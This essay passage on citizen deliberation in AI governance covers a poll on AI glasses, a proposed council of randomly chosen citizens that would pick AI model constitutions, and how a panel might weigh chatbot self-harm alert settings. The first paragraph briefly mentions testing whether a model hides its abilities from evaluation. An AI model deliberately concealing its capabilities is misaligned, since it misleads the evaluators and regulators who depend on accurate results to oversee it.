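Participants in the poll on AI glasses learned little about how AI works, which supports the objection that they can't judge technical matters. A longer briefing would help, but most people won't gain in a few days the interactional expertise a regulator needs to question a developer closely. A panel like this should not vote on whether an evaluation method can detect a model that hides its abilities.

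Participants need much less technical knowledge to decide whether they would accept being recorded by a stranger's glasses in exchange for better help for blind people. But they need accurate information from experts about what the glasses record and who can see the recordings. Thomas Christiano recommends this division of labour, in which citizens choose the trade-offs and experts advise on the means.

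*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public, and developers would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, would evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform.

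The proposal gives the council real influence over a question of values. But the center would probably also help prepare the briefing, so the council would need independent advisers to check it. Choosing a constitution would achieve little if models don't follow it closely, and the council would have to rely on technical experts to find out whether they do.

Many practical decisions combine both kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot for teenagers alerts parents when a conversation suggests self-harm. In tests, one setting misses 2% of serious cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless conversations, while a more sensitive setting misses 1% and raises a false alarm in 15%. Parents and teenagers on a panel can say which is better because they know what a false alarm could do to a family, but they can't tell whether the 2% figure is accurate, since that depends on how the developers built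 the test. A teenager might still notice that the test conversations don't sound like a teenager wrote them. The developers would then have good reason to repeat the test with real conversations, and the panel should see the new figures before it chooses.
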